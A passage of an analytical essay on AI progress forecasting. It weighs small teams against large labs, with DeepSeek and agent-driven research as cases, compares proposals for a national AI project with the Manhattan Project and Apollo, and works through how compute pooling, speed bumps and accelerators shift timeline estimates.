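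Reasoning models followed a similar path. In 2022, nine researchers at Google showed that language models solve more problems if the prompt includes examples worked out step by step. The method required no extra training, but it worked best on very large models such as Google's PaLM, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists at 2.5 × 10^24 training FLOP. A small group could develop the method with few resources only because a large group had already built the model. OpenAI then used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason this way, and released it in 2024 without disclosing its training compute.

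Author counts are a rough measure of team size, because some companies credit nearly everyone who helped and no paper lists the people who made the chips. Still, the gap between three or eight authors and a modern company's list is too large for crediting customs alone to explain. In these cases, organisations with far more compute developed ideas that had come from small groups.

### The small teams that failed

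A history of successful projects can't show how often small teams succeed. Suppose 1,000 small teams each have a 1% chance of a major advance, and five large projects each have a 60% chance. On average, small teams would produce ten advances and large projects three. A historian would credit small teams with most of the progress, although 99% of them failed.

Failed small teams leave little record, because they may publish nothing or their papers may go unread. The 2017 preprint reports results only for work cited at least once, which excludes about a third of the papers from 1954 onwards. James Evans, who co-wrote it, told UChicago News that "most things are going to fail" and recommended that funders back many small, unconnected efforts.

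The failures missing from the historical record matter most to anyone betting on a particular small laboratory. They matter less for an AI timeline because one success anywhere is enough, as in Byrnes's scenario of a small group that finds a simple core of intelligence. In the example, at least one small team is almost certain to succeed, but that depends on how many teams are trying and how likely each is to succeed, and neither number is in the historical record.

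### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, is the most disputed recent example of a small team. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Reviews such as *LLMs4All* (2025) rate the model as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released about half a year earlier.

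The team behind DeepSeek's V3 model was small compared with its American rivals but much larger than the one behind the transformer. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) names more than 100 of V3's authors in its reference list. The team has since grown. In the alphabetical author list for DeepSeek's V4 model in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the first 80 names span a part of the alphabet with about 40 names in V3's list.

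The $5.6 million is the cost of one training run, and DeepSeek said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. If that run accounted for the same share of research and development spending as final runs did at OpenAI or MiniMax, DeepSeek's total would be about $25 million to $58 million. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example of the experiments such figures leave out. To choose one setting for one stage of post-training, the institute ran four versions for 36 hours, each on 256 chips, which used about 37,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported 5,000 GPU-hours for all of V3's post-training.

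DeepSeek-V3 used less compute than its rivals, but not surprisingly little. It activates 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times GPT-3's total and a sixth of GPT-4's. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million, and concluded that DeepSeek hadn't departed from the known scaling laws.

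DeepSeek did contribute methods of its own. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) highlights a form of attention that needs less memory and a new way to spread work evenly among the experts in a mixture-of-experts network without adding a penalty to the training objective. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of DeepSeek's later V4 models needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the attention memory that V3.2 needed when both handle a million tokens of text.

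DeepSeek also drew heavily on other people's published work, beginning with the transformer. V4's training uses Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters that Keller Jordan and a few collaborators published in 2024. Such borrowing is normal, and DeepSeek publishes its own methods too.

Using other companies' model outputs is more contentious. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that three US security agencies had accused DeepSeek and five other firms of "industrial-scale" distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation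 is standard within companies. DeepSeek, for example, built V4 by training specialist models for mathematics, programming and other areas, then distilling them into one.

People who think methods matter most conclude from DeepSeek that a talented team can make up for a shortage of chips. Sceptics reply that it was following a path richer companies had already found, possibly with help from those companies' models. Both are partly right. DeepSeek is good evidence that one or two hundred people with about 2,000 chips could come within months of the frontier, but much weaker evidence that such a team could reach it first. By DeepSeek's own estimate, V4 was still about three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning, even with roughly three times V3's training compute.

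### New laboratories with large budgets

Some investors are betting that a small team can lead if it has enough money. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion that year when it had about ten employees. The founders planned to do research for a couple of years before selling anything, so outsiders have little to judge the company by.

Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, raised about $2 billion in its first year. It released Tinker, a service for customising open models, and published a study of on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model corrects them token by token. DeepSeek cites that study, along with earlier work by others, for the method it used to combine V4's specialist models. The research was evidently useful, but a competitor could use it within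 months.

In late 2026 the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. So far this is evidence against the idea that money and a few excellent researchers are enough, though it isn't a fair test of laboratories only one or two years old, especially if their best work is secret.

### Agents in place of staff

AI agents make it harder to say what counts as a small team. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, about as much as 440 people do in a year. This comparison overstates the agents' work, because the parallel-work penalty should apply to them as it does to people, but no mathematics department could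 have assembled that much labour in four days.

The origin of the idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, two people had the idea and thousands of agents carried it out, much like the earlier division between the transformer's authors and the companies that scaled it up. According to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof in November. Their project was tiny by author count but relied heavily on AI, and its proof removed the outside force that OpenAI's version needed.

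A few people with a lot of compute can therefore direct as much labour as a large project can, so staff size is a less reliable measure of what a laboratory can do.

Small budgets also go further than they used to. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes how people guided agents through a month of research on computer models of cells. The agents' DeepSeek models processed 75 billion tokens, all but 1.4 billion of which were stored text that the system could reuse cheaply. The estimated cost was $7,703, about what the median OpenAI researcher spends on AI in three days at list prices. Experiments accounted for $4,040 of that, more than the agents' labour. Outsiders would have no chance of noticing a project this cheap, though they might notice the chips needed to run 10,000 agents for four days.

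## The Manhattan Project comparison and proposals for a national AI project

Some policymakers want a state-led programme that would pool money, compute and researchers to build advanced AI, even though a handful of people with enough chips can now direct thousands of AI agents. They usually call it an AI Manhattan Project, after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Analysts have compared AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution and dozens of other things, but *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds that nuclear weapons have become the favourite comparison.

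### The wartime project

A few people made the discoveries that led to the atomic bomb, and the best physicists of the time had not expected them. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a US Energy Department history, recounts that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of practical atomic power as "moonshine". A year later Enrico Fermi split uranium nuclei without realising it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found evidence of fission just before Christmas 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out what it meant. The first bomb exploded six and a half years later.

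Most of the spending came after the discoveries. The project had spent $16 million by the end of 1942 and then spent $939 million in 1944, according to monthly figures from the official history that a reader posted below Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the total cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In its peak year the project took 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and 1% of federal spending.

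Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, found in personnel records that the Manhattan Project had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944. Turnover was high, and about a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site, left each month. He estimates that roughly half a million people, or one in 250 Americans, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, never had more than a couple of thousand workers. The 0.3 Manhattan Projects in McCarthy's joke would be about 38,000 people if he was counting the whole project at its peak, or about 600 if he meant Los Alamos alone.

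### What the project's leaders knew

By 1942 physicists understood why a bomb should work. They knew that uranium-235, which makes up one part in 140 of natural uranium, splits when slow neutrons hit it and releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. They could estimate with pen and paper how much of it a bomb would need. Martin and Halina conclude in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the hard scientific work was over before the project started.

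That is mostly right about the physics, but the government was still taking a large risk. A bomb requires a chain reaction with fast neutrons, and in 1940 nobody had the enriched sample needed to test whether uranium-235 would sustain one. The computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) that officials approved the project before anyone had demonstrated a chain reaction of any kind. Nobody had shown that factories could produce uranium-235 or plutonium in quantity, either.

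Nobody knew which production method would work. In January 1942 scientists estimated when each one would deliver results, but their estimates were "no more than guesses", according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 account. A review that May found that none of the four methods was clearly ahead, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. Three would separate uranium-235 by pumping gas through porous barriers, spinning it in centrifuges, or using electromagnets. The fourth was the pile, an early nuclear reactor that would turn ordinary uranium into plutonium.

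According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the reviewers recommended pushing all four methods to full production because money was available and the outcome of the war might depend on it. In November the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge. They sent the other three methods straight to full-size plants without pilot plants, according to Atomic Archive.

If each of the four methods had independently had a 50% chance of working in time, a project that tried all four would have had a 94% chance that at least one worked. Trying several methods also made the date of the first bomb easier to forecast than the method. In an early report that the National Security Archive has published, government advisers judged two methods "definitely adequate", including the centrifuge. They also expected bombs within three or four years if the country made every possible effort. The project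 dropped the centrifuge, but the first test still came 3 years and 7 months after the full-scale effort began in December 1941.

### Money, direction, secrecy and a rival

People use the Manhattan Project comparison to argue for more money, central direction, secrecy, or beating a rival. The wartime record supports some of these arguments much better than others.

A lack of money is no longer a good reason for a state to take over AI development. Around 2019, Martin and Halina thought that only a wealthy state, and probably only one at war, would devote Manhattan-scale money to a single technical project. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a report for Epoch AI, calculate that 0.4% of US GDP would now be about $122 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, about six times as much,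 Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Some of that spending is unrelated to AI, and several competing projects share it.

Private finance also makes AI harder to stop. The historian Adam Tooze argues that the difference between AI and the bomb is political economy. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. The wartime project had to satisfy very few people. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave it what amounted to unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about it.

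A better argument for central direction is that the project's leaders could pay for several methods at once, skip pilot plants and borrow 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury when copper ran short. Barak attributes most of the cost to the schedule, since the leaders chose to save time whenever they had to choose between time and money. After the war, other countries built bombs for much less.

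But the same government had been slow for the previous two years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes the delays in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. An American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months, and the physicist Leo Szilard thought slow officials had delayed the bomb by at least a year.

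AI companies already build quickly without government direction. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in just over four months, when even 16 months would usually be considered fast. A government could help most where companies lack legal authority, for example by giving them priority for power equipment or redirecting electricity from existing plants.

Secrecy worked better against the American public than against rival governments. Physicists in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union noticed that their American colleagues had stopped publishing, and guessed why. Soviet spies obtained details of the bomb's design, which the historian Richard Rhodes estimates probably saved their country two years. This happened despite the guards, informants and background checks described in CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*.

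A large AI project would be at least as hard to hide as the Manhattan Project. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that rivals could detect one from its energy use and the movements of well-known researchers. If rivals detected the project but the public did not, secrecy would mainly harm public forecasts, much as an ordinary American in 1944 had far less information for forecasting the atomic bomb than Stalin did.

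The race against Germany turned out to be a mistake. German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, but the Allies feared they were close until an intelligence mission in 1944. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project. It could also have delayed the Soviet bomb, since there would have been fewer secrets to steal.

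The United States has a more capable rival in AI than Germany was in the race for the bomb. DeepSeek estimates that its V4 model is only three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning. That doesn't show that China's government is running a crash programme to build advanced AI, so the United States could still end up racing against a programme that doesn't exist. But whether fear of a Chinese programme is justified matters little for a timeline. The Manhattan Project brought the bomb forward even though Germany wasn't close to having one.

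### Apollo and the earlier AI programmes

A fair test of state-led projects has to include more than the Manhattan Project. The Congressional Research Service compared the project with the Apollo programme and with federal research on energy technology after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

| Programme | Cost in 2008 dollars | Duration | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion | 5 years | 0.4% |
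| Apollo | $98 billion | 14 years | 0.4% |
| Energy technology research | $118 billion | 35 years | 0.1% |

Energy research cost more in total than either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program and is widely regarded as less successful. The Congressional Research Service emphasises that the bomb and the Moon landing were single, clear goals, and that the government was the customer. Energy research had to produce technologies that were diverse, clean and commercially attractive, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported large fuel projects that industry thought too risky, closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen.

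Two government programmes in the 1980s tried to build advanced AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and spent roughly $400 million over a decade on parallel computers designed for logical reasoning. It produced working prototypes, but ordinary computers soon matched their speed, and none came close to the conversing, reasoning machines its founders had described. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993. It wanted to build a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The research was useful to later work on self-driving cars, but the programme fell far short of the machine intelligence it was meant to deliver.

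Much of the difference comes from whether people already knew how to reach the goal. When Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, a person had already orbited the Earth, and engineers knew the physics of getting to the Moon. They still needed a much larger rocket and a lot of testing. In 1983, nobody knew how to make a machine see or converse. Strategic Computing is the more informative of the two failures because, like Apollo, it had a government customer and fairly concrete goals.

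But it also had far less money than Apollo, which cost roughly 50 times as much after inflation, so perhaps the AI programmes were too small. For image recognition, though, the lack of today's methods was probably a bigger obstacle than the budget. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, could do at most about 1.9 billion operations a second. At that speed, training AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, would have taken one Cray-2 about eight years, or eight of them about a year. Strategic Computing could have afforded eight, although this rough estimate ignores the machine's limited memory and the lack of a large collection of labelled images.

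Training GPT-4 on a Cray-2 would have taken more than 300 million years. No budget could have bought enough computing power, even if the programme had a complete description of the transformer. The 1980s programmes therefore lacked ideas for some abilities and both ideas and hardware for others.

AI developers today know more than they did in 1983 but less than the bomb's designers did in 1942. CSIS argues that the AI race depends on known mathematics and network designs, and that innovation lies in refining them and in access to chips. That fits the past few years well, since companies have greatly improved their models by enlarging and refining a design from 2017. But developers still can't calculate a larger model's abilities the way physicists calculated how much uranium a bomb needed.

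The success of an AI project would also be harder to recognise. Martin and Halina note that everyone at the first bomb test knew it had worked, whereas researchers don't agree on what would count as general intelligence. A national project would therefore have to define general intelligence before it could set a deadline.

### Aschenbrenner, the Commission and the Genesis Mission

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected frightening demonstrations of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories to change officials' minds in Washington. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He didn't think this required nationalisation, and suggested the companies might work with the military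 as Boeing does.

Aschenbrenner's project would have a small staff of a few hundred researchers but a trillion-dollar computing cluster. By December 2026 the companies hadn't merged and no such site existed, but his deadline was still at least a year away. He presented the project mainly as a prediction, though he also argued that it should happen.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal its top recommendation, calling for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons notes.

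The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the US government has created to a national AI project. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order requires the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, which researchers will use to train models for particular sciences and build agents that test hypotheses. It also called for at least 20 challenges in areas such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The Department of Energy (2025) said the aim was to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

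By July 2026, federal agencies had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications and committed more than $5 billion to them, Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The average is about $18 million per project, and the total is about as much as OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

Genesis is therefore very different from the programme that the Commission recommended. Its main purpose is to apply AI to science, and although the order also mentions accelerating AI development, it sets no goal of building AGI. It doesn't merge companies or pool their chips, and it depends on annual funding from Congress. Its many goals and outside partners make it more like federal energy research than the Manhattan Project. It could still bring advanced AI forward a little, for instance by improving chips or power supplies, but its launch is not evidence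 that Aschenbrenner's prediction is coming true.

### How far a national project could advance compute

Berg and Ho estimated what a real AI Manhattan Project could do if the government started one, consolidated private chips and spent a similar share of GDP to the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They concluded that it could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. One of their two calculations starts from NASA's peak share of GDP, which they put at 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year today:

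1. The project spends this amount for three years, with 80% going to hardware. Chips do 1.3 times as much per dollar each year, so the money buys as much computing power as $779 billion would buy at first-year prices.
2. Nvidia's H100 chip provides about 22 billion operations a second per dollar, so the hardware can do at most 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second.
3. Training uses about 40% of a chip's maximum speed, but using less precise numbers doubles that speed. The project therefore gets about 1.4 × 10^22 useful operations a second.
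4. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

The other calculation extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to US customers, which gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho say these could do about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. With the 40% utilisation and lower precision from the list, they would do about 1.8 × 10^29, close to Berg and Ho's headline figure.

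The two-year gain comes from comparing this run with the usual trend. If the largest training runs grow 4-fold a year from GPT-4's size in early 2023, they reach 2 × 10^29 in late 2029. The estimate isn't very sensitive to the budget. Apollo alone took 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project. Halving the budget to match would halve the size of the run, a difference of six months' growth at the usual rate.

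Electricity might be harder to get than money. Berg and Ho estimate that the cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. They think the government could supply this from the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, or by taking power from existing plants. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026) put the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, so the cluster would need almost eight times as much power within little more than a year.

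The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts may also be too low. At the power use of current H100 servers, 27 million chips would draw about 38 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. Berg and Ho reasonably assume that newer chips will be much more efficient, but they also list 40% utilisation among their assumptions. If they lowered the power estimate because of this, they lowered it too much, since a chip running at 40% of its maximum arithmetic speed usually draws far more than 40% of its maximum power. Training across several sites would make it easier to get enough power.

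Companies were already on course to spend at least as much as the estimate assumes, and they have since gone well beyond it. The $740 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026 is about three times the project's annual budget. The government would contribute mainly by concentrating compute in one project. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the existing chips would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute, or about a year of growth at the usual rate.

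Most of the remaining gain depends on using every chip for one 100-day training run, which would leave the country with no AI chips for experiments or for serving users during that time. If the project instead gave the final run a tenth of its yearly compute, roughly the same share as OpenAI in 2024, the run would get the equivalent of 36 days on all the chips. The lead would then fall from two years to about 1.3 years, or less if some chips kept serving the public.

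Berg and Ho mention two other reasons for caution. Such a large increase normally requires a series of smaller runs to find problems, and these take time no matter how many chips are available. A government might also start the project because of a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, in which case the project would begin just as the chip supply was failing.

### How much time it saves if software is the limit

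A two-year lead in training compute doesn't mean that advanced AI arrives two years sooner. Two years of 4-fold growth is a 16-fold increase. If software efficiency grows 6-fold a year, effective compute already grows 24-fold a year, so a 16-fold increase is worth less than one year of ordinary progress:

time saved = ln(increase in training compute) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Software growth a year | Time saved by a two-year lead in compute | Time saved by a 1.3-year lead |
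|---:|---:|---:|
| 3-fold | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| 6-fold | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| 10-fold | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |

The faster software improves, the less time extra chips save. These figures assume that more compute can always replace better software. Innovations whose benefits grow with scale could make the larger run more valuable than it appears in the table.

If the ability needs an idea that nobody has had, getting the chips sooner might save no time. For example, if the chips would be ready in five years and the idea in eight, having the chips in three years would still leave the ability eight years away. Byrnes's simple learning algorithm is an extreme example, since it would need only about one gaming graphics card, and a cluster of 27 million chips would bring it no closer.

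The project could save more time if it used the pooled chips for experiments. If five equal companies merged, the combined team would have five times the researchers and experiment compute that each company had before. In Whitfill and Wu's research equation, with the parallel-work penalty λ at 0.7, software would initially improve about three times as fast as it did at each separate company. But that assumes the companies had learned nothing from one another. If they already copy each other's methods within months, they get most of this benefit without merging.

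Anthropic apparently sees better uses for its chips than one enormous run, since it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A government that took over AI companies' compute for a run 2,000 times that size might slow the research behind much of AI's recent progress.

### One project or several

The best argument for a single project is security. Aschenbrenner thinks China could steal the leading companies' methods and finished models, and that private companies can't protect themselves against a determined state. A government could vet researchers, watch them and guard the data centres. If this worked, it would also slow the copying that lets smaller groups catch up cheaply.

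Aschenbrenner also expects competition to make companies careless about safety. A merged project with a clear lead could delay a training run for three months to investigate a warning sign, while a company with a close competitor might not. This advantage depends on the lead being real, and a project that believed China was just behind would face the same pressure. The Manhattan Project's leaders overestimated the German program for most of the war.

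The case for several projects is strongest when nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose a government can fund one large project or four small ones, each trying a different approach with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one small project succeeds is then 59%. If the right approach is known and success depends mainly on size, the large project might have an 80% chance and be the better choice. If nobody knows the right approach and the large project backs only the most popular one, its chance might be 30%.

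A single project can also back several approaches, as the Manhattan Project did. But its teams answer to the same leaders, who can be wrong about all the approaches at once. Those leaders cancelled the centrifuge after eleven months of war, and it later became the standard way to enrich uranium. The mistake, if it was one, did little harm in 1942 because other methods worked. Cancelling an idea would do much more harm if it was the only one that could have succeeded. With several independent companies, a researcher whose employer rejects an idea can take it elsewhere.

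A merger might also lose time at first. Companies would have to combine their code, chips and management, and the government's record from 1939 to 1941 suggests that the government might take a year or two to organise itself. This delay could cancel the whole gain in the table. Investors now fund data centres because they expect profits, and they might stop if the state took control of the product.

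Both sides also object to concentrated power. Aschenbrenner argues that company heads shouldn't control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that courts, laws and elections have restrained governments for centuries. Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. She notes that the American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. A national project would move decisions about AI from several chief executives to a single government chain of command, possibly with one person at the top.

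Even the security argument has a weakness, because a single project would put the best methods in one place. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, could give the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb because he worked with the people solving its hardest problems.

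## How speed bumps and accelerators reshape a forecast

A national AI project is one of many things that could change the pace of research. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute listed four "speed bumps" and seven accelerators that might slow or speed up progress towards AI. Any of them can change the spread of likely dates, even if the median stays the same.

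### What happened to the 2012 lists

The speed bumps were an end to Moore's law (the trend of chip density doubling about every two years), running out of easy discoveries, societal collapse, and disinclination. Disinclination covers people choosing not to build AI or stopping others from building it.

Chips still improve, but more slowly than Moravec assumed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the gain in AI chips' cost-effectiveness at about 30% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Companies have made up for this by spending more, and the world's stock of AI computing power still roughly tripled in 2025.

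Easy discoveries have probably become scarcer in chip design, where each improvement now takes many more researchers. It is less clear whether the same has happened in AI software, because efficiency has kept rising while the number of researchers and their compute also rose. Society hasn't collapsed, and OpenAI published GPT-3 a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the largest global disruption since 2012.

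Disinclination had little visible effect until 2026. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes the letter as the starting point for its proposals.

The accelerators were more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, faster science in general, economic incentives, and the incentive to be first. Most of them arrived. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that training datasets had recently grown 2.7-fold a year, though good human-written text is becoming scarce and developers rely more on synthetic data. The economic incentive is now very large. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports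 that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $47 billion in May 2026, more than five times what it had been five months earlier. AI tools have also begun to speed up AI research.

Neuroscience seems to have contributed least. The transformer came from work on machine translation, and its designers didn't need a theory of the brain. Byrnes's scenario in effect assumes that an acceleration from neuroscience is still to come.

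### A worked forecast

Muehlhauser and Salamon's lists don't include an estimate of how far a forecaster should move a date. Suppose the work left before advanced AI is equally likely to take 4, 8 or 16 years at today's pace. After year 2, the pace halves (25% chance), stays the same (50%) or doubles (25%). The table shows the year advanced AI arrives in each case.

| Work left at today's pace | Pace halves | Pace holds | Pace doubles |
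|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 years | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 years | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| 16 years | 30 | 16 | 9 |

In the 8-year case, for example, six years of work remain after year 2. At half the pace, that work takes 12 years, so AI arrives in year 14.

Adding a possible speed bump and a possible accelerator leaves the median at 8 years and the chance of arrival within five years at exactly one in three, but the mean rises from 9.3 years to 10.25. The earliest possible arrival moves from year 4 to year 3 and the latest from year 16 to year 30, each with a probability of one in twelve. Looking only at the median and the five-year chance would give the false impression that the speed bump and the accelerator cancel out.

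Speed bumps and accelerators don't cancel out, because the time left equals the work left divided by the pace. On average, 7.3 years of work remain after year 2. Halving the pace adds 7.3 years, while doubling it saves only 3.7. Equal percentage changes in pace also have unequal effects, since a 50% cut doubles the wait and a 50% increase shortens it by a third. A complete halt can add any number of years, but an acceleration can't save more than the time left.

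Stopping all research for one year after year 2 would delay every date in the table by one year and leave the spread unchanged. A slowdown, by contrast, causes a longer delay when more work remains, adding 2 years in the 4-year case and 14 years in the 16-year case.

The example has a single change of pace, but in reality more than one can occur. The 8-year case might have two possible speed bumps, such as a chip shortage and a loss of investor confidence, each with a 25% chance of halving the pace after year 2. If they are independent, there is a 56% chance that neither happens and arrival stays at year 8, a 38% chance that one happens and arrival moves to year 14, and a 6% chance that both happen and arrival moves to year 26. If they always occur together, the chance of no delay rises to 75% and the chance of arrival in year 26 rises to 25%. The median is 8 years either way, but the mean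 rises from 11.4 to 12.5 years.

A speed bump can also set off an accelerator, which narrows the spread. A war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips but also persuade a government to pool the chips it already had.

The pace may also depend on how hard the problem is. Investors are more likely to lose patience if AI turns out to be hard, and to spend more if it turns out to be easy. If the overall chances stay at 25%, 50% and 25%, but the pace never doubles in the 16-year case and never halves in the 4-year case, the median is still 8 years and the mean rises to 11.75. The chances of arrival in year 3 and in year 30 each double to one in six.

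### A model of slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues modelled a specific speed bump, a slowdown in the growth of compute. They started from two trends between 2019 and 2025. The length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, METR's time horizon, doubled every seven months, and the compute OpenAI used for research and training also grew at a steady exponential rate. Their model has two equations:

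time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, E is experiment compute and A is software efficiency. F can be any smooth function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation resembles Whitfill and Wu's research equation, but it leaves out researchers, so experiment compute is the only input. In the long run, software efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, software efficiency and the time horizon also grow half as fast.

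The steady trends imply that F is a power law, meaning each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which training compute varied but the algorithms didn't. The relationship was close to a power law over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They describe the evidence as consistent with the theory but not decisive.

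The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, it arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins, as in the 16-year case above.

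The model assumes that extra labour can't improve algorithms, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers and find that halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The correction is small, but it counts only OpenAI's staff, which has been growing 1.6-fold a year. AI agents have added research labour much faster. If their work can partly replace experiments, the true slowdown could be well below 45%.

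The delay is much shorter if software progress doesn't depend on compute growth. Suppose a milestone is four years away with compute growing 4-fold a year, and that growth now slows to 2-fold a year.

| Software progress | Yearly growth in effective compute | New wait | Delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3-fold a year, slows along with compute | falls from 12-fold to 3.5-fold | 8 years | 4 years |
| 3-fold a year, unaffected | falls from 12-fold to 6-fold | 5.5 years | 1.5 years |
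| 10-fold a year, unaffected | falls from 40-fold to 20-fold | 4.9 years | 0.9 years |

If the milestone also needs an idea that will take nine years to find, the slowdown causes no delay in any of these cases.

Recent trends don't fit strict proportionality well. When reasoning models appeared in 2024, progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. Compute growth shows no sign of having sped up to match. But training reasoning models takes a lot of compute, and a speed-up while compute was plentiful is weak evidence about what would happen if compute were scarce.

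### Chips, power and money

The leading companies haven't slowed down yet. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold.

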